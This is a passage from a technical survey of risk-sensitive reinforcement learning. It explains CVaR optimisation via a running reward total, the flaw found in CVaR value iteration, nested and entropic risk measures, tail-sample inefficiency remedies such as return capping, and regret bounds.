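
For a fixed t, the inner problem is to minimise the expected amount by which the return falls below t. This is an ordinary average, but of a quantity that depends on the whole return. *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria* (Bäuerle and Ott, 2011) shows that adding one number to the state turns the inner problem into an ordinary Markov decision process.

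Call the number b. It starts at t, and each reward r reduces it by r, so b is what the agent still has to earn to reach the threshold. The agent pays nothing along the way, and at the end it pays b if b is positive. Without discounting, the lowest expected shortfall W then satisfies

W(s, b) = minₐ E[ W(s′, b − r) ]

where s′ is the next state and W(s, b) = b₊ at the end of the episode. With discounting, b becomes (b − r)/γ and the right-hand side is multiplied by γ. This is a Bellman equation, and backward induction solves it. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the expected shortfall is linear in the probabilities of the actions, so a policy without any randomness is always among the best. It also notes that if returns lie between −B and B, the search for t can stay within that range.

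For the example with a first reward of 0 or 20, three thresholds show how the search works:

| Threshold t | Best action after 0 | Best action after 20 | Expected shortfall | t − 2 × shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | A | A | 0 | 5 |
| 10 | B | A | 2 | 6 |
| 30 | B | B | 14 | 2 |

With t = 10, an agent that received 0 still needs 10. A leaves it 5 short, and B leaves it 40 short with probability 0.1, which is 4 on average, so B is better. An agent that received 20 is already 10 above the threshold. A keeps it above the threshold, while B's loss would leave it 20 short, so A is better. With these choices, the average shortfall is 4 in the half of episodes where the agent received 0 and 0 in the other half, or 2 overall. The formula then gives the correct value, 10 − 2 × 2 = 6.

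This also keeps the agent from changing its plan. In the two-state problem at α = 0.7, the best threshold is 10. An agent that reaches state 1 and still measures shortfall below 10 expects a shortfall of 24 from the risky action and 10 from the safe one, so it takes the safe action as planned. It changed its plan earlier because it reset α, and with it the threshold. On this basis, Bäuerle and Ott offer a time-consistent interpretation of CVaR.

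### What the running total costs

The main drawback is the extra continuous dimension. With only 1,000 environment states, a grid of 2,000 values for b produces two million augmented states. The right grid depends on the scale of the rewards, and the range it has to cover can grow with time. For example, *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) derives similar equations for a broader class of static risk measures, and its accumulated cost after t steps can lie anywhere from 0 to t.

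If costs are not discounted and the episode has no fixed length, the total cost may have no upper bound. Carpin, Chow and Pavone study this case because robots' tasks end, but not at a time known beforehand. They assume that every step has a positive cost and that, whatever the robot does, it can reach the end of the task from every state. They then impose a time-out and bound the resulting error.

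The search over t adds another difficulty, because the quantity to maximise can have flat stretches and several peaks. In the example it stays at 5 for every threshold from 5 to about 8.9, then rises to 6. A search that starts at 7 has no slope to follow and ends with A in both cases. This hardly matters with a complete table of W, because one can read off the best threshold. It matters more for methods that learn by trial and error and cannot fill in a whole table. Muni and colleagues add that these methods suffer from a sparse learning signal, which has led practitioners to cap rewards or introduce risk aversion gradually.

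### From one threshold to a whole curve

For CVaR, a candidate threshold t amounts to a curve that assigns a penalty to each total cost: zero up to t, then rising with slope 1/α. A mixture of two CVaRs adds two such curves with different thresholds. A general spectral risk measure mixes CVaRs at infinitely many levels, and the sum of infinitely many bent lines can be any increasing convex curve g whose slope stays within the largest weight. This is why Bäuerle and Glauner search over functions. Their formula for costs is

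min over g of { min over π of E[g(C)] + ∫₀¹ g*(φ(u)) du }

where φ is the weighting function, here with u running from low costs to high ones, and g*(y) is the largest value of xy − g(x) over all x. The integral charges each curve a price, without which the best choice would be a curve that assigns no penalty to anything. For CVaR the price works out as t, and the formula reduces to the threshold formula.

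The inner problem is still manageable, but the augmented state now needs two extra numbers, the discounted cost so far and the current discount factor. CVaR needs only one because rescaling a bent line gives another bent line. Bäuerle and Glauner prove that a best policy and a best curve exist under mild continuity conditions.

The outer problem is much harder. Bäuerle and Glauner approximate g by straight segments between m equally spaced points and show that the error is at most 2φ_max·c/(m − 1), where φ_max is the largest weight and c is the highest possible total cost. If the largest weight is 5 and costs range up to 100, an error of at most 1 requires 1,001 points. The search then has 1,001 dimensions and is not convex, and each candidate curve requires solving a new Markov decision process. They suggest a global method such as simulated annealing. The bound is a worst case, so fewer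 points may be enough, but beyond small problems the result is more a proof that the optimum can be approximated than a practical method.

### Keeping a running risk level

The drawbacks of the running total made another idea attractive. In a different paper from the one on percentile criteria, also from 2015, Yinlam Chow, Aviv Tamar, Shie Mannor and Marco Pavone proposed to track the risk level itself. They built on a result by Georg Pflug and Alois Pichler. The worst α fraction of all episodes consists of some share of the episodes that pass through each possible next state, so the overall CVaR is a combination of CVaRs from those states, each at its own level:

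CVaR_α(G) = min over ζ of Σₛ ζₛ · CVaR_yₛ(G | s), with yₛ = αζₛ/pₛ

Here pₛ is the true probability of state s, and ζₛ is the probability the adversary in the dual form assigns to it, which is at most pₛ/α. The level yₛ is the share of episodes through s that belong to the tail. The more weight the adversary puts on a state, the larger this share and the closer yₛ is to 1, the level that gives the ordinary mean.

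Chow, Tamar and colleagues added y to the state and applied this formula at every step. In each pair (s, y), the agent takes the action with the best value, given that the adversary then chooses the weights, which determine the next values of y. The resulting algorithm is often called CVaR value iteration. Because y lies between 0 and 1 whatever the scale of the rewards, the same grid suits every problem. The algorithm also seemed to produce the best policies for all starting risk levels at once.

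Many papers used the method, including one on motion planning for automated vehicles, and researchers widely believed it was exact if the grid was fine enough. Hau and colleagues showed in 2023 that it can be wrong no matter how fine the grid is.

### The counterexample

The proof uses the two-state problem above, now at α = 0.5. The risky policy has a CVaR of (0.2 × (−50) + 0.3 × 10) / 0.5 = −14. The safe policy has a CVaR of 0, because the worst half of its episodes are the ones that start in state 1. The best possible CVaR is therefore 0, but CVaR value iteration gives 4.

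To see where the 4 comes from, let ζ be the weight that the adversary puts on state 1. Both states have probability 0.5 and α is also 0.5, so the risk level in state 1 is equal to ζ. The combined value for each action is then:

| Weight ζ on state 1 | Risky | Safe | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.4 | −14 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The true CVaR of a policy is the lowest value in its column, which is −14 for the risky policy (at ζ = 0.4) and 0 for the safe one (at ζ = 1). The right procedure is to find these two minima and take the larger. CVaR value iteration takes the better action for each ζ first and only then lets the adversary choose, so it finds the minimum of the last column. In symbols, it computes the right-hand side of

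max over π of min over ζ ≤ min over ζ of max over π

and treats it as the left-hand side. The two sides can differ because whoever moves second has an advantage. On the right the agent moves second. It plays safe if the adversary chooses 0.4 and takes the risk if the adversary chooses 1. But no adversary exists in the real environment, and the agent in state 1 has no ζ to react to. It has to settle on one action (or one probability for each), and neither is worth 4.

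The earlier papers had assumed, explicitly or implicitly, that the order made no difference. Hau and colleagues suspect that the mistake went unnoticed because the formula is correct for evaluating a fixed policy, where there is nothing to maximise. Their result does not affect methods that keep a running total, which maximise over both the policy and the threshold.

A wrong value would do little harm if the policy were still right, but it need not be. In another of their examples, state 2 pays 200 and state 1 offers three actions, here called bold, medium and cautious:

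| Action in state 1 | Reward | CVaR at α = 0.25 | CVaR at α = 0.5 | CVaR at α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | −600 (probability 0.25) or 600 (0.75) | −200 | 0 | 133 |
| Medium | −100 or 400, equally likely | −100 | 50 | 100 |
| Cautious | 0 | 0 | 0 | 67 |

At α = 0.5 the medium action is best, with a CVaR of 50, but CVaR value iteration never chooses it. The method compares only the actions' CVaRs from state 1 onwards, and at every risk level from 0 to 1, either the bold or the cautious action has a higher one. It therefore picks one of those two, with a computed value of 100 and a true CVaR of 0. Keeping a running total leads to the right choice, because with a threshold of 200, the expected shortfall in state 1 is 150 for the medium action and 200 for each of the others. Hau and colleagues also show that larger rewards for the bold action can make the loss from choosing wrongly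 arbitrarily large.

### The evaluation gap

Godbout and Durand explain why a formula that evaluates fixed policies correctly fails when an algorithm optimises with it. The actions of the optimised policies depend on the running risk level, unlike those of the fixed policies, and the formula can fail even to evaluate such policies correctly. Godbout and Durand define the evaluation gap as the value the algorithm computes for a policy minus the policy's true CVaR, and they prove that this gap is never negative. Any error therefore makes the policy look better than it is, which is a problem in applications where safety matters.

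In the three-action problem at α = 0.5, CVaR value iteration produces a policy that is cautious in state 1 if the level there is 0.5 or less and bold if it is higher. According to the algorithm, the adversary's best choice is to leave the probabilities unchanged. The level then stays at 0.5, the agent plays cautiously, and the value is the average of 0 and 200, which is 100. But the worst half of the episodes are those that start in state 1, and they return 0. The adversary could select only these episodes by putting all its weight on state 1, but that would raise the level there to 1 and switch the policy to the bold action, which has a mean of 300. The real agent would never switch, because it arrives in state 1 with a level of 0.5.

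Godbout and Durand generalize this into a test. The gap is zero exactly when one can assign a risk level to every partial history so that the levels match a worst-case reweighting of complete episodes, the levels average out correctly at each step, and the policy prescribes at each level the action it actually took. In the example, the worst-case reweighting requires a level of 1 in state 1, while the cautious action requires 0.5 or less.

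A policy that ignores the risk level always passes the test, and so do some policies that use it. For example, a policy that takes the medium action at risk levels of 0.5 or more and the cautious action below that has a computed value of 50 and a true CVaR of 50, which is the best possible. The algorithm doesn't choose it because another policy has a computed value of 100. Godbout and Durand leave open whether every history-dependent policy has some version without a gap. If so, a better algorithm might still find the right one.

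Their other result rules out one of the method's main attractions, a single policy that depends on the state and the running level and is optimal for every starting α. The best actions in state 1 for starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 are cautious, medium and bold, respectively. In all three cases, half of the episodes through state 1 belong to the tail, so the running level there is 0.5. The policy would have to take three different actions at the same state and level, which no algorithm can achieve, however well it handles the adversary.

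Godbout and Durand conclude that practitioners should train a policy for the particular risk level they want. They say that methods with a running total are already restricted in this way, but the restriction doesn't apply to problems small enough to solve exactly. The table W(s, b) does not depend on the risk level α, which only determines the agent's starting threshold, so one table gives a best policy for every risk level. The only remaining advantage of the running risk level is its convenient range from 0 to 1.

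### Why VaR escapes

A running risk level does work for VaR. A policy has a VaR of at least z if the probability of a return below z is at most α. When two quantiles are possible, this definition takes the upper one. The agent divides α, the allowed probability of a bad episode, among the next states. In each of these states it takes the action with the highest quantile at that state's share of α, and the overall VaR is the lowest of these quantiles.

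In the two-state problem at α = 0.3, the agent can take the risky action because its loss of 50 uses only 0.2 of the allowance. All other returns are at least 10, so the VaR is 10, compared with 0 for the safe policy.

The agent divides the allowance, rather than an adversary. Hau and colleagues prove that the calculation takes a maximum over policies and a maximum over divisions, which can be swapped without changing the result. They also correct minor technical errors in earlier work on quantiles by Xiaocheng Li, Huaiyang Zhong and Margaret Brandeau, such as a weak inequality that should have been strict.

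Adding a running total to the state also works for VaR. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) fixes a target return, includes progress towards it in the state, and minimises the probability of missing it. It then raises the target to the VaR of the resulting policy and repeats. But the usual objection to VaR still applies, because the risky policy here has the better VaR at α = 0.3 even though its worst 30% of episodes average −30.

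### A Bellman equation for nested risk

Another way out is to change the objective to nested risk, whose Bellman equation replaces the mean over next states with a risk measure:

V(s) = maxₐ CVaR_α( r + γV(s′) )

*Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes* (2009) derived equations of this type for a general class of risk measures, for both a fixed number of steps and an endless discounted problem. It also adapted the two standard solution methods used for the mean. Value iteration applies the equation repeatedly, and policy iteration alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. The best policy depends only on the current state, so the agent needs no running total, threshold or risk level.

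With a nested objective, the agent gives up control over the distribution of the whole return. *RASR* (2022), a paper on entropic risk, calls nested objectives typically too conservative, and the ten-step example in the previous section is consistent with this. But nested CVaR can also permit too much risk, so it is not a reliably cautious substitute for the CVaR of the whole return. In the two-state problem at α = 0.7, the nested agent values the risky action at 14.3 and state 2 at 10, and the CVaR of these two numbers is about 11.2. It therefore takes the risk, even though the worst 70% of its episodes then average −7.1, compared with 2.9 if it plays safe. The objectives differ because the nested adversary can multiply the probability of the loss by at most 1/0.7 once the agent is in state 1, whereas the static adversary can concentrate on the loss alone and ignore the gain of 100.

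### A Bellman equation for entropic risk

The entropic risk measure is the one in common use that applies to the whole return and still has a Bellman equation without a running total. The reason is that an exponential turns a sum into a product. The measure depends on the average of e^(−βG), and if the agent has already collected a reward r, this average contains the constant factor e^(−βr). A constant factor does not change which action is best, so the agent can forget about r. The equation is

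V_β(s) = maxₐ Ent_β( r + γV_γβ(s′) )

where V_β is the value at risk aversion β. Discounting shrinks later rewards, and the equation accounts for this by multiplying β by γ at every step. The best policy therefore depends on the state and the time but not on past rewards. With γ = 0.99 and β = 0.1 at the start, β falls to about 0.0007 after 500 steps, and from then on the agent is almost risk-neutral.

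Without discounting, β stays constant, and the agent can use the same rule at every step of an episode with no fixed length. *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (2024) covers this total-reward case, and Su and colleagues published a version of Q-learning for it in 2025. Q-learning estimates the value of each action from sampled steps, so it doesn't need transition probabilities.

But an undiscounted exponential can grow without limit. Suppose that a robot receives a penalty of 1 per step and finishes its task at each step with probability 0.1. It takes ten steps on average, but once β exceeds about 0.105, the exponential of the total penalty grows faster with episode length than the probability of a long episode shrinks. The entropic risk is then infinite, and if it is infinite for every available policy, the measure can't be used to rank them.

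To use the simpler equation, the designer has to accept this particular attitude to risk, including its dependence on the scale of the rewards. The agent also ignores how the episode has gone so far, even when that matters to the designer. In the example, it makes the same choice between A and B whether the first reward was 0 or 20.

EVaR avoids the scaling problem but has no such Bellman equation. Hau and colleagues found that a published scheme for tracking its risk level step by step gives wrong values even for a fixed policy. But EVaR is the maximum over β of an entropic risk minus a penalty, and this maximum can again be swapped with the one over policies. *RASR* therefore solves a series of entropic problems instead of one EVaR problem, each with its own Bellman equation, and picks the best result. The outer search is over a single number, as with CVaR, but the inner problems need no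 running total. The paper also covers uncertainty about the transition probabilities.

A policy's EVaR is a lower bound on its CVaR at the same α. However, maximising EVaR can give a lower CVaR than maximising CVaR directly, because any policy that maximises EVaR is also optimal for some entropic risk measure and so does not depend on past rewards. In the same example with α = 0.5, an agent that maximises EVaR chooses A whatever the first reward was, which gives a CVaR of 5. An agent that kept a running total of its rewards would get 6.

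## Why does learning from the worst outcomes take so much data?

Adding a running total to the state gives the agent the memory it needs, but it may still need a lot of experience. If the transition probabilities are known, the agent can compute the expected shortfall exactly. An agent that learns from sampled episodes has to estimate it, and at the usual risk levels of 0.01 to 0.05, few of those episodes are in the tail.

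### The policy gradient for CVaR

The policy gradient for the mean multiplies each episode's return by the sum of ∇log π over its actions. The threshold formula gives a similar expression for CVaR. For a fixed threshold t, the formula contains only an ordinary expectation, so the same identity applies with −(t − G)₊/α in place of G. The best threshold moves when the policy changes, but near a maximum a small change in t makes no first-order difference. One can therefore set t to the VaR and treat it as a constant:

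∇CVaR_α(G) = (1/α) E[ 1{G ≤ VaR} · (G − VaR) · Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) ]

Here 1{G ≤ VaR} is 1 if the return is at or below the VaR and 0 otherwise. Aviv Tamar, Yonatan Glassner and Shie Mannor published an estimator of this kind in 2015. The agent runs a batch of episodes, estimates the VaR as the return at the boundary of the worst α fraction, and averages the expression over the batch. With α = 0.05, the agent learns from only 50 episodes in a batch of 1,000.

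The factor G − VaR is never positive, so each update lowers the probabilities of actions from bad episodes, most strongly for the worst episodes. Actions from good episodes become more probable only when other actions become less probable.

Using so few episodes makes the gradient estimate noisy. Ido Greenberg and colleagues show in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* that if the agent could sample episodes directly from the tail, the variance of this estimate would fall to at most α times its usual value (a twentieth when α = 0.05).

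### Blindness to success

More episodes reduce noise, but they don't help if the gradient is zero. Suppose that of 100 episodes, 90 time out with a return of −32 and 10 reach the goal with a return of 0. At α = 0.05, the VaR is −32. The failures get zero weight because their return equals the VaR, and the successes get zero weight because theirs is above it, so the agent learns nothing. Even an agent that succeeded in 94% of episodes would get no signal, because the worst 5% would still all be failures.

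Greenberg and colleagues call this blindness to success, and they prove that an agent is unlikely to escape it by chance. With batches of 400 episodes, α = 0.05 and identical returns in the worst quarter of the distribution, the probability of escape within a million updates is below one in ten million. Larger batches lower this probability further, because the agent escapes only if sampling error puts the estimated VaR above those identical returns.

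The main example is a maze in which the short path to the goal crosses a guarded zone. In one episode out of five, a guard is present and crossing the zone lowers the return by a random amount, 32 on average. The long path avoids the guard and has the best CVaR at α = 0.05. During training with the standard gradient, the agent took the long path in up to half of the episodes, but none of these were among the worst 5%. In most updates, the worst episodes all ended before the agent reached the guard or the goal, and all had a return of −32.

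The remedy in the 2022 paper has two parts. The first starts training at α = 1, the ordinary mean, and gradually lowers the risk level to its target over the first 80% of training. The second samples difficult conditions more often, such as episodes with a guard, and reweights them to correct for the change. Neither part was enough on its own in the maze. With only the gradual risk level, the agent learned the short path, and with only the sampler, it still failed to learn the long one.

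In a driving game at α = 0.01, the agent had to follow an erratic car that braked hard in about one in 25 episodes. The combined method cut the CVaR of the cost by 28% relative to the baselines, while the standard CVaR gradient did worse than an agent that ignored risk. However, the objective matches the target CVaR only in the last fifth of training. The sampler also requires control over at least some of the environment's randomness, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible elsewhere.

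### Capping good returns

*Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) needs no such control. It keeps all episodes but replaces any return G above a cap C with C. The agent then maximises the mean of min(G, C).

This is the running-total problem in another form. Maximising the mean capped return is the same as minimising the expected shortfall below C, because min(G, C) = C − (C − G)₊. If C is the VaR of the best policy, it is also the best threshold, so any policy that maximises the mean capped return has the best possible CVaR.

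The cap also lets the agent receive its reward step by step. If the cap is 10 and the rewards are 4, 5 and 6, the adjusted rewards are 4, 5 and 1. An ordinary policy gradient algorithm can use these adjusted rewards to estimate which actions helped, whereas the original CVaR gradient gives every action in an episode the same weight.

The choice of cap determines whether capping the returns changes the expected gradient or only its noise. Capping at the current policy's VaR gives the same expected gradient as CVaR, apart from the factor 1/α, because subtracting the VaR from the capped returns gives exactly the weights in the CVaR gradient, and subtracting a constant from every return leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged. In the example with 90 failures, that cap would be −32, all 100 capped returns would be equal, and the gradient would still vanish. With a cap of −20, the successes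 count as −20 and the failures as −32, so the agent can learn from the difference.

But nobody knows the best policy's VaR in advance, so Mead and colleagues move the cap gradually towards the current VaR and never let it drop below a minimum. The CVaR of any known policy is a safe minimum, because it can't exceed the best policy's VaR. They usually choose a value slightly above the CVaR of a policy that does nothing, and assume that this value doesn't exceed the best policy's VaR either.

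They tested the method on a betting game, a navigation task for a car, two versions of the guarded maze, and Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing. The baselines included the original CVaR gradient and CVaR-PPO, which applies the common policy gradient algorithm PPO to the worst α fraction of episodes. In the harder maze, at α = 0.05, six training runs per method ended as follows:

| Method | Long path (best CVaR) | Short path | Did not reach the goal |
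|---|---|---|---|
| Return capping | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR-PPO | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Original CVaR gradient | 0 | 0 | 6 |

In the simpler maze, CVaR-PPO also found the long path consistently but needed about twice as many steps. On the navigation task the two methods performed about equally, except that two of eight CVaR-PPO runs never learned to reach the goal. (The main plot leaves these two out, and an appendix includes them.)

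The method is sensitive to the minimum cap in ways the theory would not suggest. Setting the minimum to the best policy's VaR worked best in the betting game but worst in the mazes, where it led agents to the short path. Mead and colleagues think a low cap helps in the mazes because the agent is at first indifferent to path length, so it has time to discover the longer path. In Lunar Lander, the do-nothing minimum did not work consistently, so they instead used the CVaR of a risk-neutral policy, which took another 400,000 steps to train.

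### Crediting rewards as they arrive

Q-learning with a running total has a similar problem with delayed rewards, because its only signal is the penalty at the end of the episode, which is usually zero. *Predictive CVaR Q-Learning* (Kim and Min, 2026) splits the expected penalty into two functions and learns each separately.

As before, let b be what the agent still has to earn. The tail probability P(s, b, a) is the chance that the remaining return will be at most b. The tail value F(s, b, a) is the expected remaining return when returns above b are counted as zero. The expected shortfall is then bP − F, and the agent picks the action that minimizes it.

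For example, suppose the agent needs 9 and chooses between the earlier policies A (always 5) and B (usually 10, but −30 one time in ten). For A, the tail probability is 1 and the tail value is 5, which gives 5 − 9 = −4. For B, the tail probability is 0.1 and the tail value is −3, which gives −3 − 0.9 = −3.9, so B is slightly better.

Unlike the final penalty, the tail value can be built up one reward at a time:

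F(s, b, a) = E[ F(s′, b − r, a′) + r · P(s′, b − r, a′) ]

Each reward counts immediately, multiplied by the probability that the episode will end in the tail. The tail probability has its own equation, which sets it equal to its expected value at the next step. Kim and Min prove that acting greedily on the two functions never makes the CVaR worse, assuming that no single value of the remaining return has positive probability. The objective is still the CVaR of the whole return, but it is estimated differently.

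The algorithm also reuses each episode for a whole grid of thresholds, since changing the threshold changes b but not the recorded states and rewards. To counter blindness to success, the agent starts each episode with a threshold drawn at random around its current best estimate, so it behaves more boldly in some episodes than in others.

The tests used two small problems and α = 0.1:

| | Risk-neutral agent | Predictive CVaR Q-learning | Best possible |
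|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 1.96 | 2.45 | 2.50 |
| Grid world | −58.37 | −55.84 | −53.34 |

On the decision tree, the method closed about 90% of the gap in CVaR between the risk-neutral agent and the best policy. In the grid world, where an agent had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, it closed half. Ordinary Q-learning with a running total was less stable on both tasks.

The grid-world agent's tables also started from values learned with a risk-neutral policy. Kim and Min found that without these starting values, agents failed to learn good paths even with random thresholds. So the new equations make better use of the data, but exploring over thresholds alone did not overcome blindness to success. Both problems were small enough to store every value in a table.

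### Adding a gradient for quantiles

Because VaR has a Bellman equation that uses every episode, and CVaR is the average of the VaRs at all levels up to α, a gradient for VaR can also serve CVaR. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, maximise a weighted sum of the two expressions:

(1 − ω) · CVaR_α(G) + ω · (average of VaR_β(G) over β from 0 to α)

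Both terms equal the CVaR, so the objective doesn't depend on the weight ω. The first term gives the usual CVaR gradient. For the second, the agent draws a level β at the start of each episode, and a neural network predicts the quantiles of future returns. As rewards arrive, the algorithm updates β to match the remaining part of the original quantile.

An action then gets a score that depends on whether its outcome reached the predicted quantile. At a level of 0.05, the action scores 0.05 if it did and −0.95 if it fell short. If the prediction is right, these scores average zero. Good outcomes now raise the probability of the actions that led to them, so successful episodes contribute to learning.

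Although the two objectives are equal, the combined updates are not guaranteed to find the best policy. Luo and Delage prove that the best policy for VaR maximises their score when the predicted quantiles are already those of that policy, but leave open whether training from arbitrary starting values reaches it. They suggest reducing ω to zero during training, which leaves the ordinary CVaR gradient at the end. They also restrict the search to policies that depend only on the current state, so the method may be unable to represent the best plan when it depends on past rewards.

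They compared the method with return capping, an earlier policy gradient version of Kim and Min's idea, and two other CVaR methods. The three tasks were a guarded maze at α = 0.1, and Lunar Lander and a pendulum-balancing task at α = 0.2. They ran every method with ten random seeds and reported the results as learning curves. They updated the policy after every 20 episodes, so each update had only two or four episodes in the tail. Their method was the only one that consistently took the safe path in the maze, and the only one that landed on the safe side in nearly all Lunar Lander episodes. On the pendulum task, the original CVaR gradient also avoided risk well but learned more slowly.

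The maze result is weaker evidence against return capping than it looks, because Luo and Delage set the cap to the VaR of the best policy, a setting that had worked badly in the mazes of Mead and colleagues. Their version also left out the PPO updates that the original used. The predictive method failed in both the maze and Lunar Lander. Luo and Delage suggest that, in the maze, a neural network may struggle to predict the tail probability reliably from accumulated rewards. These failures are a reason for caution about Kim and Min's results, which were obtained with tables rather than neural networks.

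### Learning from single steps

When risk is measured per stage, the tail consists of the worst steps rather than the worst episodes, and an agent can learn from a single uninterrupted run. In *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) minimise the CVaR of the cost of one step once the system has settled into its long-run behaviour. This objective differs from the CVaR of the return.

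The method updates three estimates after every step. The first is the VaR of the cost. At α = 0.1, the estimate rises by 0.9 times the step size when the observed cost exceeds it and falls by 0.1 times the step size otherwise. These movements balance when one cost in ten exceeds the estimate. The second is a table of action values for the modified cost

v + (C − v)₊/α

where v is the estimated VaR and C is the cost of the step. This is the threshold formula applied to single steps, and it turns the problem into one of average cost. The third is the policy, which moves gradually towards the actions with the lowest values. It has to move slowly because every change in the policy also changes the VaR that the first estimate is trying to follow.

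Wang and colleagues prove that the first two estimates follow their moving targets. For the policy, they prove only that it converges to a locally optimal policy if it comes close enough to one late enough in training. The proof for the action values also requires a reference state that the system occupies more than half the time under every policy, a condition that many problems don't meet.

One test compared the new method with RED, Rojas and Lee's algorithm from *Burning RED*, on a six-state machine-replacement problem at α = 0.1, over 30 runs of a million steps each. The new method ended with the best policy in all 30 runs. RED did so in 28 runs when costs followed a normal distribution and in 29 when they had heavier tails. Averaged over training, the CVaR was about 0.001% above the optimum for the new method and 0.035% above it for RED.

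These differences are tiny, and the initial tables already selected the best policy, so the test mostly measured how often each method strayed from it. In another comparison with three sets of starting values, both methods found the best policy every time. The problem also violates the condition on the reference state, so the result is evidence that the method can work even when its theoretical assumptions don't hold. On an energy-storage problem with 216 possible policies, the method found one with the lowest possible CVaR in all 30 runs when it first explored at random for at least 5,000 steps, and in 29 runs when it explored for 2,000.

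### Regret bounds for CVaR

Experiments show which estimators need less data, but not the minimum that any method needs. Theorists usually study that minimum through regret, which for CVaR is the gap between the best possible CVaR and the CVaR of the policy the agent used in each episode, summed over K episodes.

A rough calculation suggests that a small α greatly increases the amount of data needed. *Risk-Averse Learning with Varying Risk Levels* (2025) quotes a lemma that bounds the error in CVaR by U/α times the largest error in the estimated distribution function, where U bounds the outcomes. If returns lie between 0 and 100, an error of one percentage point in the distribution function can shift the CVaR at α = 0.05 by up to 20. Since the error in an estimated distribution shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, by this reasoning the same accuracy takes 1/α² times as many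 samples as at α = 1, or 400 times as many at α = 0.05.

The true cost is lower. Bastani and colleagues gave regret guarantees for a broad class of static risk measures in 2022, and Kaiwen Wang, Nathan Kallus and Wen Sun obtained sharper ones for CVaR in 2023. Chen (2026), in *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI*, sets out the 2023 bounds and improves one of them. With S states, A actions and returns between 0 and 1, the main terms are as follows, leaving out logarithms:

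| Result | Condition on returns | Regret over K episodes | Episodes for an average gap of ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Kallus and Sun | None | √(SAK) / α | SA / (α²ε²) |
| Wang, Kallus and Sun | Density bounded away from zero | √(SAK/α) | SA / (αε²) |
| Chen | None | √(SAK/α) | SA / (αε²) |

Wang, Kallus and Sun also proved that no algorithm can do better than √(SAK/α) on every problem. Going from the mean to α = 0.05 therefore multiplies the number of episodes needed by 20, not 400. This matches intuition, since only one episode in 20 belongs to the tail.

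The algorithm in all three rows keeps a running total and estimates the transition probabilities by counting. It subtracts a bonus from the estimated shortfall of actions it has rarely tried, so they look better, and then picks the threshold and policy with the best estimated CVaR. The earlier analysis needed the density condition, which excludes every problem with discrete returns, to show that this threshold was close to the true VaR. Chen found that the condition is unnecessary.

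His argument starts with a threshold of 0, which always gives an estimated CVaR of 0 because returns can't be negative. The chosen threshold b must give an estimate at least as high, so b − (estimated shortfall)/α is at least 0. The estimated shortfall is therefore at most αb, which is at most α because b is at most 1. A quantity between 0 and 1 has a variance no larger than its mean, so apart from estimation error the shortfall has a standard deviation of at most √α. The CVaR formula divides the shortfall by α, so this bound becomes √α/α = 1/√α.

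The bound is tight only for very long training. Chen notes that the remaining terms, which still grow with 1/α, become negligible once K exceeds both S²A²H⁴/α² and S³AH²/α, where H is the number of steps in an episode. For a small problem with 100 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and α = 0.05, the first threshold is about ten trillion episodes. The analysis also assumes that the agent knows the reward distributions and has to learn only the transitions.

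A practical version has to round the running total to a grid, which adds an error of up to H/α times the grid spacing in each episode. Keeping this error below 0.01 in the same problem would require 40,000 grid points.

### Larger problems and other risk measures

These bounds assume a table with an entry for every state, while return capping and quantile gradients are meant for neural networks. *A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2024) offers one way to handle larger problems, by converting the static problem for any OCE into ordinary reinforcement learning with a running total. The method needs an ordinary algorithm that is optimistic, meaning its estimated values are too high by at most a known error. The agent picks the threshold with the best optimistic value, and its regret is at most the sum of the algorithm's errors.

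This step of the proof does not depend on how the algorithm stores its values. A guarantee for an ordinary algorithm with function approximation would therefore carry over, but only if it held when the state included the running total. For CVaR, the sharpest result in the 2024 paper still assumed a density bounded away from zero.

*Provably Efficient Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Human Feedback* (2024) studies nested CVaR with function approximation. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* studies static CVaR, with an agent that learns a parametric reward function from comparisons, some of them corrupted. Each comparison is between an episode and the same reference episode. This is enough for CVaR because subtracting the reference's fixed return shifts every policy's CVaR by the same amount, which leaves the regret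 unchanged.

A second line of theory assumes a simulator that can sample the next state from any state and action. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* bounds the number of samples needed to evaluate policies under static risk measures with such a simulator. The bound grows with the cube of the episode length and with the square of a constant that depends on the risk measure. This constant is 1 for the mean.

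*On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) studies nested risk. For rewards between 0 and 1, its bound on the amount of data needed grows with the square of u(−1/(1 − γ)), where u is the utility function that defines the optimized certainty equivalent and 1/(1 − γ) is the highest possible return. The bound therefore depends on how bad the largest conceivable loss would be.

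For CVaR this utility is −1/(α(1 − γ)), so the bound grows as 1/α². Mortensen and Talebi prove that this dependence on α is correct for nested CVaR, for which the best earlier bound grew as 1/α³. The rate can't be compared directly with Chen's, because Chen's counts whole episodes and concerns static risk. For the entropic measure the utility is exponential. With γ = 0.99 and β = 0.1, this makes the bound about five million times the bound for the mean, ignoring logarithmic factors.

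Some of the apparent need for data comes from the methods of proof. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies nested entropic risk. As β approaches zero, its bound for learning values should approach the best known bound for the mean, but it remains larger by a factor of γ²/(1 − γ), which is about 98 at γ = 0.99.

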